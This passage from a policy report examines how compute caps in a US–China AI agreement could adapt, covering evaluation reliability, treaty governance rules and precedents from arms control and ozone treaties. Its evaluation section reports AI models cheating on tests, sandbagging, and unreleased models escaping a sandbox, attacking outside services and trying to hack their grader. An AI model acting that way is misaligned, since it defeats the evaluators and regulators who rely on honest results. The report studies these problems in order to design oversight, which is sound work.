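If assessors disagreed widely, the result would depend on how their estimates were averaged. If one assessor said 0.2 per cent and another 5 per cent, the ordinary average would be 2.6 per cent and the company would fail. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for small probabilities, would be exactly 1 per cent. American and Chinese negotiators would have to settle details like this as well as choose the assessors, and the project expects that choosing auditors alone would be harder between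 two countries than within one.

### How far to trust the measurements

Other people can try to repeat the results of capability tests, but those results can depend heavily on how the testers treat awkward cases. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. If an agreement had set a limit of 40 hours, the scoring rule would have decided whether the model exceeded it.

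There is no obviously correct rule for scoring a model that cheats on a test. A tester who wants to know whether the model can do the work honestly should count cheating as a failure. But a model that cheats may also be able to do the task properly, and its willingness to cheat is a reason for concern. Counting every cheat as a failure might therefore make a model look safer than it is.

Tests can also become useless between reviews. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026, 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. Epoch AI had revised some of the problems in the meantime, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But a body that met once a year could have had only one reading between a very low score and a nearly perfect one. After that, the test could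 no longer show whether newer models were better.

This is especially awkward for a rising cap, because the models available for testing were trained under the old limit, while the decision is about models that nobody has trained yet. The pass mark needs a margin to allow for the difference, and FrontierMath results suggest that the margin might have to be very large.

Different measures can also show different trends. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarks show its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper path of improvement, while Epoch AI's independent figures showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. An agreement that tightened its cap when progress sped up could therefore tighten it based on one source but not the other.

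According to Scholefield and colleagues, Righetti thinks a model that can't pass a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology, for instance, may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. On this view, a low score is a good reason to raise a cap, so the problem at first looks smaller.

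But a low score is reassuring only if the model did its best. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and might then hide what they can do. A developer might also train a model to do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Some models also interfere with the test itself. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted computing environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the models also tried to hack the system grading them.

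One reply is to use several tests. Suppose a cap can rise only if models pass three tests, and each test wrongly clears a dangerous model one time in ten. If the errors are independent, all three tests will wrongly clear it one time in a thousand. If the errors have a common cause, such as a model that recognises tests in general, the risk may stay close to one in ten. Extra tests also delay harmless increases. If each test clears a safe model nine times in ten, three independent tests will all clear it only about 73 per cent of the time.

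Keeping test questions private helps prevent a company from training its model on them, but the model could still recognise that it is being tested. Private tests also need secure computers, because a company that runs the model on its own machines could record the questions and train on them before the next round.

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect sandbagging. They could give a model a little extra training on AI research tasks and check whether its score rose more than that training should explain. They could also use AI systems to search a company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. Both checks need far more access than an ordinary outside tester has.

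Amodei's September 2026 essay proposes to provide that access through embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with much the same access as its employees. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. They would report incidents, check that the company followed its safety commitments, and help assess both how it trained its models and how the finished models behaved. He says they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

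Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. He now wants legislation to include them, along with required risk assessments and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

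Embedded evaluators seem the most useful of these replies, because they can see how a company produced a score. They could notice that it had trained a model to fail or tested a weaker version than the one it was using. But they can't make a test measure the right thing, and confirming that a company keeps its promises doesn't show that the promises are good enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, and an evaluator who confirmed that Anthropic met them would not address his objection.

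An international gate would also need evaluators whom a rival government trusted. An American non-profit working inside an American company might satisfy Congress, but the Chinese government would probably want its own people there. Those people would then have access to the company's most valuable secrets.

### One gate under two defaults

Suppose a strict threshold of 10^25 FLOP is due to rise to 10^26, and the parties make the increase depend on how well existing models do AI research. A joint American and Chinese team tests the best model trained under the current threshold on 200 private research tasks. The threshold rises only if the model completes no more than 20 per cent of them, a limit that includes a margin for the stronger models that would follow.

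A test of 200 tasks gives only an estimate, so the agreement uses the 95 per cent confidence interval. The model passes if the whole interval is below 20 per cent and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the result is unclear.

| Tasks completed | 95% interval | Result | Cap under "hold" | Cap under "advance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 7–17% | Pass | Rises to 10^26 | Rises to 10^26 |
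| 18% | 13–23% | Unclear | Stays at 10^25 | Rises to 10^26 |
| 30% | 24–36% | Fail | Stays at 10^25 | Stays at 10^25 |

The default affects only the middle row, but that row covers every score from just above 15 to about 26 per cent. Halving the range would take four times as many tasks, and good research tasks are slow and expensive to write.

The same model could fall into any of the three rows, depending on how the team scores cheating. Suppose it completes 24 of 200 tasks honestly and cheats on another 40. If the team counts the cheating as failure, the score is 12 per cent and the model passes. If it discards those tasks, the score is 24 out of 160, or 15 per cent, and the smaller sample makes the result just unclear. If it counts the cheating as success, the score is 32 per cent and the model fails. The parties would have to agree on the scoring before seeing the results, because afterwards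 each would know which rule it preferred.

If the result is unclear and algorithmic efficiency triples over the following year, the cap at the end of that year permits three times as much efficiency-adjusted compute as on the day of the test under the hold default, and 30 times as much under the advance default. If the model was harmless, holding will have denied developers a year of larger runs. If it was close to automating AI research, advancing will have let developers train much stronger models, which a later cut to the cap cannot undo.

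That difference favours holding the threshold when a test result is unclear, but this default also gives opponents of the increase a reason to keep the result unclear. A government that wanted to slow its rival could dispute the choice of tasks or withdraw its testers. If the default were to raise the threshold, developers would have a reason to keep the result unclear, and could withhold records or provide a version of the model that kept breaking down. The agreement could count missing records as a failure when the developer was responsible, and let the remaining testers finish when a government withdrew its own.

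Retests also need a limit. A model whose true success rate is exactly 20 per cent has about a 4 per cent chance of passing one such test by luck. If its developer could demand ten independent tests and keep the best result, the chance would rise to about one in three. The parties could instead allow a single retest within three months, with 800 new tasks, and combine the two results. If the combined result was still unclear, the cap would stay at 10^25 until the next yearly test.

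## Who can change a threshold, and how quickly

A test result can change a threshold only after someone with the authority to change it accepts the result, and algorithmic efficiency keeps growing in the meantime. An adaptive agreement therefore needs rules on who decides, how many must agree, and which limit applies until they do.

### From test to threshold in MIRI's draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules. It creates a technical body to carry out inspections and tests, and an Executive Council to oversee that body. At first the Council has only two members, the United States and China. It appoints the technical body's Director-General for four years, renewable once.

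Under Article XIII, the technical body may test any model from a declared training run, using methods it chooses. Its officials would watch for dangerous abilities, gains in efficiency, and new ways of prompting, which can make an old model much better at a dangerous task without further training. The results are meant to inform decisions about changing the thresholds, but no particular score requires a change.

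Article III offers two ways to act on the results. Ordinarily, the technical body proposes a new threshold, and either member of the Council, the United States or China, can veto it. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the threshold immediately. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it by consensus, so either country can end it by withholding approval.

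Suppose the Director-General learns of a major discovery and cuts the strict threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. If the two countries still disagree after thirty days, the threshold returns to 10^24 FLOP. A declared data centre with 10,000 H100s could then complete a 10^24 FLOP run in just over a day, so the emergency power would have delayed that run by a month. Article III also leaves open whether the Director-General could make the same cut again on day thirty-one, and repeated cuts could make the temporary power permanent.

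Each country has a stronger power under Article IV, which requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP. If the emergency cut lapsed, either country could still refuse each run between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. In practice, one country can tighten the limit to as low as 10^22 FLOP, but both must agree to loosen it. This works like a voting rule, though MIRI doesn't present it as one. The approval requirement also lets either country block its rival's harmless runs, and the rival would probably do the same in return.

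Exceptions can also loosen the limit without a new threshold. The technical body may allow runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medical technology if the Director-General considers them safe and neither Council member objects. Many generous exceptions could have much the same effect as a higher cap.

Article XIV covers larger revisions. Amendments take effect once the United States and China agree on them. Other countries can recommend amendments, but the Council doesn't have to adopt them. All parties meet for a review conference every three years, though Article XIV gives the conference no power to change a threshold. MIRI says the interval may need to be shorter because AI changes so quickly.

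### Larger councils and yearly meetings

Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives many more countries a vote. It was published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Executive Council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. The Director-General has the same thirty-day emergency power. The Council can keep a change in force after that by consensus or, if it reaches none within 24 hours, by a majority of the members present.

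Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to set the threshold for every party, even if the United States and China voted against it. Exemptions for particular projects need a two-thirds majority. Raising the threshold for everyone could therefore be easier than exempting one medical project.

A council like this could usually reach a decision, but the United States or China might not obey it, since neither is likely to let six other governments set its limit on AI training. Scher and colleagues keep their Council small partly for this reason, and partly because a change that needs fewer governments can happen faster.

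In the two-country version, a monitored run can't begin without written approval, whereas the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft counts a run as approved if the international agency doesn't respond within thirty days. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes, so a run would be approved by default only if the agency forgot to act or had too few staff to keep up.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil have drafted a compute-cap treaty with more frequent reviews. It sets a strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP and a lower one of 10^21 FLOP, above which developers must show that they follow safety rules. The parties meet at least once a year to review the strict threshold. Miotti and Wasil call both numbers imperfect proxies that will need updating, and they recognise that dangerous systems will take less compute as algorithms improve.

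The draft is less clear about who would make the changes. One article has the yearly conference discuss them, while another has an international agency adjust both thresholds. That agency wouldn't exist when the treaty took effect, because the parties promise only to negotiate its creation in good faith. The draft also has no voting rule for the conference. In the first years, a government that opposed a change could therefore dispute both the change and the procedure for making it.

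### How the EU and California revise their thresholds

Laws already in force show how a single government or union can revise a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. Article 51, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons.

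The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting what EU law calls a delegated act. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. The Commission can also designate individual models as posing systemic risk (European Commission, 2025), so it doesn't have to change the threshold for everyone to cover one worrying model below it.

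In February 2026, the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), which relied on a report of an internal note. By 9 April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Nothing appears to have changed since.

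The EU's case also shows that "updating" a threshold can mean raising or lowering it. Bertuzzi calls the number outdated because it dates from 2023 and tens of models were expected to exceed it within months, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to select only the most advanced models. But if algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year since 2023, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would have needed 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP with 2023 methods. If the aim is to catch every model above a certain level of ability, that is a reason to lower the threshold. Negotiators who promise to keep a threshold up to date should first agree on which aim it serves.

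California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update that definition, but only the legislature can change it. Because most new state laws take effect the following January, acting on a recommendation would usually take about a year.

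None of these thresholds appears to have changed through its own revision procedure. President Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations ended only because his successor revoked the whole order. This lack of revisions is weak evidence about how an international body would behave, since the European and Californian rules are new and neither prohibits any training. But it shows that a legal duty to keep a threshold current doesn't guarantee prompt action, even when no rival state has a veto.

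### The cost of waiting

A fixed cap loosens by a factor of g, the yearly gain in efficiency, for every year spent waiting for a decision. The table applies this to the waiting times in the drafts and in the AI Act. The first column of results assumes that a ban on algorithmic research has cut g to 1.3. The others use the common estimate of 3 and Ho's best guess of 10.

| Delay | Example | g = 1.3 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
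|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | MIRI's emergency changes | 1.02 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | Longest objection period for a delegated act | 1.1 times | 1.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | Miotti and Wasil's conferences | 1.3 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| 3 years | MIRI's review conferences | 2.2 times | 27 times | 1,000 times |

Few decisions would be delayed the full three years. If a discovery came halfway between two of MIRI's conferences, the parties would wait eighteen months for the next one, and at g = 3 the cap would loosen by a factor of 5.2. MIRI's technical body could also act sooner. The three-year figure applies if the Council blocks every change and the conference is the next chance to press for one.

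Delay also affects the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues point out that if efficiency triples each year, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor falls by two-thirds each year. Their draft requires monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents. After three years without an adjustment, less than one H100 could do what 16 could at the start. MIRI fears that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubts that anyone could or should monitor them. This is one of its main reasons for wanting to restrict research. Those restrictions would also give a slow council more time.

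Delay does less harm when raising a cap than when lowering one. Better methods partly make up for a delayed increase, while a delayed cut becomes more harmful each month.

### Reviewers under pressure

The main objection to adaptive staging is that the reviewers may give in to pressure from commercial or national competition, especially if they come from governments that want their own companies to win.

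Experts share this worry. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked specialists how strongly they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They invited 379 people in September and October 2024, most of them from a network of AI policy experts run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries. Of these, 166 took part and 116 finished.

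Survey participants agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (average score 1.54, the second-highest in the survey) and that companies might play down risks to stay below a limit (1.44). They strongly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that included governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

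A panel like this would make it harder for one group to control the result, but it would also give companies a seat, and they might support compute thresholds less than other members would. In the survey, participants from the private sector slightly disagreed with using compute thresholds to select models for closer examination (−0.17), while the others agreed (0.79). Only about 25 people said they worked in the private sector, so the gap could be much smaller or larger for companies in general.

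The survey offers limited evidence on whether thresholds should change over time. Participants strongly agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), which Schuett and colleagues used to mean frequently updated. But they acknowledge that the word can also mean robust to technological change, which could describe a number that never needs updating, so supporters of both fixed and adaptive staging could have agreed. Participants clearly favoured regular checks on whether systems had exceeded a threshold (1.41). The survey had no questions about vetoes, majorities or treaties.

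Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is a practical example of the problem. The policy is a set of voluntary rules linking the abilities of the company's models to the safeguards they need. In results published in August 2025, Schuett and colleagues listed it among company frameworks that included a commitment to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

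The company argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped and others continued with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This may well be correct, but almost any participant in a race can make the same argument, and it becomes more persuasive as competition grows, when a commitment to pause is most needed.

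The comparison with a treaty is imperfect because Anthropic wrote the policy, judged its own compliance and could revise the text without anyone's consent. Its rivals also didn't have to make the same promise, whereas an agreement would bind them too. Amodei's later call for coordinated pacing fits the company's reasoning, since a shared limit would remove its reason for continuing.

However, an agreement removes that reason only while the parties believe that everyone who matters is complying. If a country outside the agreement seems to be catching up, or one party suspects another of running a secret project, reviewers will hear Anthropic's argument again. Scher and colleagues expect this, and write that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

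MIRI says its draft resists short-term pressure to relax the thresholds because both Council members must agree to any change. This protects against one government giving in alone, but is much less useful if both are under pressure at once. Suppose each government has a 30 per cent chance of supporting an unwise increase at a given review. If their decisions are independent, both will support it 9 per cent of the time, but if the same cause influences both, such as a third country's progress or an economic slump, the figure could be close to 30 per cent. Other countries would have no vote on the increase, although they would share the danger.

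### Deadlock under a veto

Requiring both governments to agree to any change prevents hasty increases, but it can also prevent necessary cuts. If each government has a 70 per cent chance of recognising that a cut is needed, and they decide independently, they will both support it only 49 per cent of the time. A government might also block a cut it knew was needed, either to win a concession on trade or to let its own companies finish their largest runs first.

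Which country benefits from deadlock depends on what happens to the cap when the two sides can't agree. If the cap stays the same, developers with better methods can train better models under it, so the country with the stronger researchers has more to gain from waiting. If the agreement schedules an increase that only a joint vote can stop, deadlock benefits whichever country has the chips to use the higher limit.

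If the two countries couldn't agree on a Director-General, there might be nobody to make a thirty-day emergency change. The Council appoints the Director-General by consensus, and Scher and colleagues name no acting replacement. Removing a Director-General would also take consensus, so one country could block the removal of an official who favoured its position.

A government that can't change a threshold may threaten to leave. MIRI's draft requires a departing country to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, which discourages leaving if the country intends to comply with those terms. Miotti and Wasil's proposal requires six months' notice and lets the country keep its chips. This makes a dissatisfied government's threat to leave more credible, and so gives it more influence over every review.

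### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

One remedy for both capture and deadlock is to require less agreement to lower a threshold than to raise it. Dalrymple's expert board, for example, could lower his thresholds by a fast vote, while increases happened on a schedule. The inspectors' approvals in MIRI's draft have a similar effect on individual runs.

The simplest way to build this into MIRI's Article III would be to reverse the default after thirty days, so that an emergency cut would stay in force unless both countries agreed to cancel it. The Director-General would no longer need both governments to be alarmed by the same evidence at once. But the Director-General and one government could keep the lower limit in place indefinitely, which would make choosing the Director-General even more contentious.

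Drafters could also let either country order a cut, while an increase still needed both. Suppose each judges correctly 70 per cent of the time, and independently, whether a cut is needed. The two rules perform as follows:

| Rule for a cut | Needed cuts made | Unneeded cuts made |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries must agree | 49% | 9% |
| Either country can act | 91% | 51% |

Which rule is better depends on how much harm each mistake would do. People who think the next generation of models could be catastrophic will accept many unneeded cuts to avoid missing a needed one, while people who expect large benefits and little danger will not. MIRI itself warns that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit.

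Mistaken cuts would also be hard to reverse if one country could lower the cap alone but both had to agree to raise it, because either government could block the correction. A country that is behind would have another reason to misuse its power to lower the cap, since a cap below its rival's needs but above its own would slow only the rival. Over several years, the cap might fall well below what either country would have chosen at the start.

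Drafters could reduce these problems by restricting threshold cuts that one country can make alone. Such cuts might expire after a year unless an independent panel found evidence for them, and each country might be allowed only one at a time. MIRI's draft already limits another intrusive power, challenge inspections, to twenty a year in any one country. Alternatively, drafters could require votes from a fifteen-member council, for example five for a temporary cut and ten for an increase.

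The agreement could also limit how far one country can lower the cap on its own. If the parties measured a threefold gain in efficiency over the past year, either country could lower the cap to a third of its previous level, while a deeper cut would need both votes. This would keep the permitted capability roughly at the level both had agreed to. But estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. A country that wanted a tighter limit would cite a factor of 10 and its rival would cite 3, so the two would need to agree on a method of measurement before any dispute began.

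If an agreement makes its threshold easy to tighten, it also needs a lower bound based on what inspectors can verify. If one country cut the limit from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP before inspectors had accounted for nearly every chip, both countries would have to obey the new limit without being able to check that the other was complying.

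## What earlier treaties show about dated and conditional steps

No treaty has yet changed a compute threshold, but governments have set limits in stages on chemical weapons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, Iran's nuclear programme and nuclear tests. Politics, money and technology also affected the outcomes, so the staging rules explain only part of them.

### Deadlines for destroying chemical weapons

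The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy their chemical weapons. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* also sets three earlier deadlines for the most dangerous kinds. *Train Wreck* (Koplow, 2013) describes the American effort to meet the deadlines. The table also gives the date the work ended.

| Share destroyed | Original deadline | United States |
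|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | September 1997 |
| 20% | April 2002 | July 2001 |
| 45% | April 2004 | Received a three-year extension |
| 100% | April 2007 | July 2023 |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States destroyed the first 20 per cent of its stockpile nine months early but finished the rest sixteen years late. Meeting the early deadlines was a poor guide to finishing on time because 55 per cent of the work was due in the last three years, and a country could meet those deadlines before most of its destruction plants were working. The drafters chose this schedule so that countries could gain experience gradually and feel no less secure while the weapons were being destroyed.

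The annex let a country that expected to miss an intermediate step ask for more time, but this didn't move the final deadline. A country could separately ask for a later final deadline, up to 15 years after the treaty took effect. In December 2006 the members gave Russia and the United States the maximum, until 29 April 2012. SLDinfo's *The Chemical Weapons Threat Remains* (2011) reports that South Korea, India and Libya received shorter extensions, and that countries had destroyed only about a quarter of all declared stocks by the original deadline. South Korea and India met their extended deadlines.

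When the other members approved the American extension to 2012, the United States had already told them that it expected to destroy only about two-thirds of its weapons by then. It destroyed almost 90 per cent by that date, but the rest took another eleven years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed no further extension, so its members needed another way to deal with the missed destruction deadline. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, set out their solution in *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011). Libya, Russia and the United States would each name a "planned completion date", report regularly on their progress and invite delegations to see the work. The decision contained no penalties. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) records Iran's objection that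 the decision didn't recognise the delay as non-compliance and left the time for completion open-ended.

Russia destroyed the last of its 39,967 tonnes of chemical weapons in September 2017, according to the OPCW (2017). That was more than five years after the final deadline, but DW's *Russia destroys last Cold War-era chemical weapons* (2017) quotes Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov describing it as "ahead of schedule". The United States finished in July 2023, two months before its own planned date.

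Most of the American delay came from domestic decisions. In 1985 officials expected the work to take nine years and cost $1.7 billion, but by 2012 the expected cost was more than $38 billion. Congress had forbidden the army to move chemical weapons between states, so the army had to build a plant at every storage site. Congress also ruled out incineration at the sites in Kentucky and Colorado, although nobody had shown that the alternatives would work at the necessary scale. Those two sites held about a tenth of the weapons and were the last to finish. Koplow also blames slow environmental permits, bad management and the changes of plan that followed the terrorist attacks of September 2001.

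The treaty's negotiators included the five-year extension with Russia's economic troubles in mind. They foresaw that a country might need more time, but underestimated how much. The OPCW's director-general was therefore only partly right when he said in 2011 that they had not anticipated the reasons for the delays.

The effect of the dates is harder to judge. The United States had begun destroying its stocks before the treaty existed, because many of the weapons were old, leaking and of little military use, so some of the destruction would have happened anyway. But when the cost of the last two plants rose by a third, the Pentagon had to justify continuing and cited the treaty as one reason. The deadline seems to have helped keep the programme going, although it still ran late.

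Other governments could be patient. Koplow writes that the remaining weapons had little true military significance, and the inspectors could see how many were left. But a country that obeyed a lower compute cap eleven years late would be training better models than its rivals throughout the delay, and those rivals would probably not accept a progress report in return.

### How governments tightened the ozone schedule

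The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its main target was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The original text first held CFCs at their 1986 level, then cut them to 20 per cent below that level from mid-1993 and 50 per cent below it from mid-1998.

Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the larger cut would apply by default unless two-thirds of the parties voting, together accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. This meant that neither a few heavy users nor a large number of countries that used very little could stop the cut on their own.

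The parties to the *Montreal Protocol* never cancelled its original schedule, and they used a procedure called adjustment to tighten it considerably. Expert panels review the science, technology and economics at least every four years, and the parties then decide whether to change the schedule. The Protocol requires six months' notice of any proposal and an attempt at consensus, with a two-thirds vote as a last resort. National parliaments don't have to ratify the decision. According to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, it binds every party and normally takes effect six months after the formal notice.

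At first, the countries voting for an adjustment also had to represent at least half of all consumption. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, instead required separate majorities of developing countries and of all other countries, so neither group could impose a schedule on the other.

The original 1987 agreement planned to halve CFCs by 1998. In June 1990 the parties met in London and agreed to end CFC production almost completely by 2000, and in November 1992, in Copenhagen, they moved the date for industrialised countries to 1996. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists further rounds in 1995 and 1997. Some of these covered the replacements for CFCs, which also do some damage to the ozone layer. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows, for instance, that in 1995 the parties cut a percentage used to calculate the cap on one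 group of replacements from 3.1 to 2.8.

Adjustments could cover only chemicals already in the treaty. To add a new one, the parties needed an amendment, which applied only to countries that ratified it. An AI agreement could similarly allow a technical vote to change a FLOP figure but not, for example, to extend the limit from training to the use of finished models.

Even the faster procedure needed at least fourteen months from proposal to effect, including the six months' notice before a meeting. The London decisions took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months after the meeting, according to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The changes of December 1995 also took eight months, based on the dates in the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a fixed compute cap becomes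 3.6 times looser in fourteen months.

The adjustment rule avoided years of ratification, but it doesn't explain why governments wanted to go further. By 1990 scientists had linked the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica to CFCs, chemical companies were developing replacements, and richer countries had agreed to help poorer ones pay for the change. Without these developments, the rule might have produced no cuts. The evidence best supports a narrower claim, that once enough governments agreed, the rule bound every party within months, including any that would have been slow to ratify.

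Cheaper substitutes for CFCs made it easier to tighten the ozone limits, because they kept refrigerators cold while doing less damage to the ozone layer. Better algorithms and data can substitute for training compute, but they can produce the same dangerous model, so a compute limit would become less effective as they got cheaper.

### A date or a finding in the Iran deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Under the deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran would receive most of the relief only after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed first steps.

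Iran met this condition in ninety days. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*, the preparations began on 18 October 2015 and the IAEA certified them on 16 January 2016. The required steps were specific, inspectors could check them, and Iran would be rewarded for completing them. A government that dislikes a lower compute cap would have no such reason to complete a test quickly.

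The next major step used a different rule. More sanctions would end, and some limits on Iran would begin to relax, on whichever came earlier of two events, as Arent Fox's *Iran Nuclear Timeline* (2018) sets out:

- 18 October 2023, eight years after the deal was adopted; or
- an IAEA report that it had reached the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful use.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231*, which endorsed the deal in July 2015, asked the IAEA to report this conclusion as soon as the agency reached it.

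Under the "whichever is earlier" wording, a good finding could bring the step forward, but the step would happen on the scheduled date even without one. Iran had some reason to cooperate with inspectors, since it might get relief sooner, but it could also get the relief by waiting. "Whichever comes later" would have made the finding a requirement. The same choice would matter in a compute agreement. If a cap rises in 2030 or when evaluators find larger models safe, whichever is earlier, it will rise by 2030 even if every evaluator objects.

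The Security Council was to stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue on 18 October 2025, provided that its old sanctions had not returned. Some nuclear limits would continue until January 2031, and Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date.

These expiry dates, or "sunsets", became one of the main objections to the deal. Critics pointed out that Iran could comply until the limits expired and then legally expand its programme. In January 2018, President Trump demanded that the limits never expire. Supporters replied that inspections and the ban on weapons would outlast the sunsets, and that Iran was unlikely to accept permanent strict limits.

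The Iran nuclear deal broke down long before its main sunset dates. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in July 2019, according to USIP's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*. The sunsets gave Trump one argument for leaving, but he had many others, and nobody can know whether he would have kept a deal that had no sunsets. If the limits had instead lasted until the IAEA reached its broader conclusion, the deal would still have depended on the next American president's willingness to stay in it.

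In October 2023 the UN's restrictions on Iran's missile programme expired on schedule. By then Iran was far above the nuclear limits in the 2015 deal, and the IAEA had not reached its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. The fixed date ended restrictions that a conditional rule would have kept. Britain, France, Germany and the European Union responded by keeping similar sanctions of their own.

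The last date shaped events even more. Under Resolution 2231's "snapback" procedure, if a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China couldn't protect Iran from the sanctions. This is the reverse of the emergency power in MIRI's draft, where a tighter limit lapses after thirty days unless both countries support it.

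The right to use snapback was due to end on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the sanctions returned in late September. Iran, Russia and China called this invalid and declared on 18 October that the resolution had expired as planned. By the end of 2025 the deal had effectively ended, and the major powers disagreed about which UN rules still applied to Iran.

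The three European governments might have acted anyway, since Iran's breaches were serious and talks had failed. But the expiry date explains much of their timing, because they would have lost the power to trigger snapback seven weeks later. Snapback worked as intended in the Security Council, where no government friendly to Iran could block it, but it could not bring Iran back into compliance or make Russia and China enforce the sanctions. An agreement on compute could likewise restore a lower cap by default, but the cap would have little practical effect if the United States or China rejected it.

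### Nuclear tests and the wait for verification

Nuclear testing provides the longest record of governments arguing about how much verification they need before taking the next step. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all tests in 1958, but couldn't agree on how to verify compliance. In early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the United States wanted seven.

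Inspections mattered because instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors who visited a suspicious site might also see military secrets. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each side's number of inspections was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government would accept, not the result of a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work and about the treaty's wording, so they might not have reached a full ban even if they had agreed on five inspections.

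In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. In effect, they postponed the part of a full ban that they couldn't verify. This made an agreement possible that year, but both countries went on developing weapons through underground tests. An equivalent AI agreement would ban only training runs so large that other countries could expect to find the data centres, and leave smaller runs for later.

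In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. The two countries agreed to test only at declared sites and to exchange information about the rock there, because the same explosion produces a stronger seismic signal in some kinds of rock than in others. They also agreed to share the measured size of some explosions so each side could adjust its instruments.

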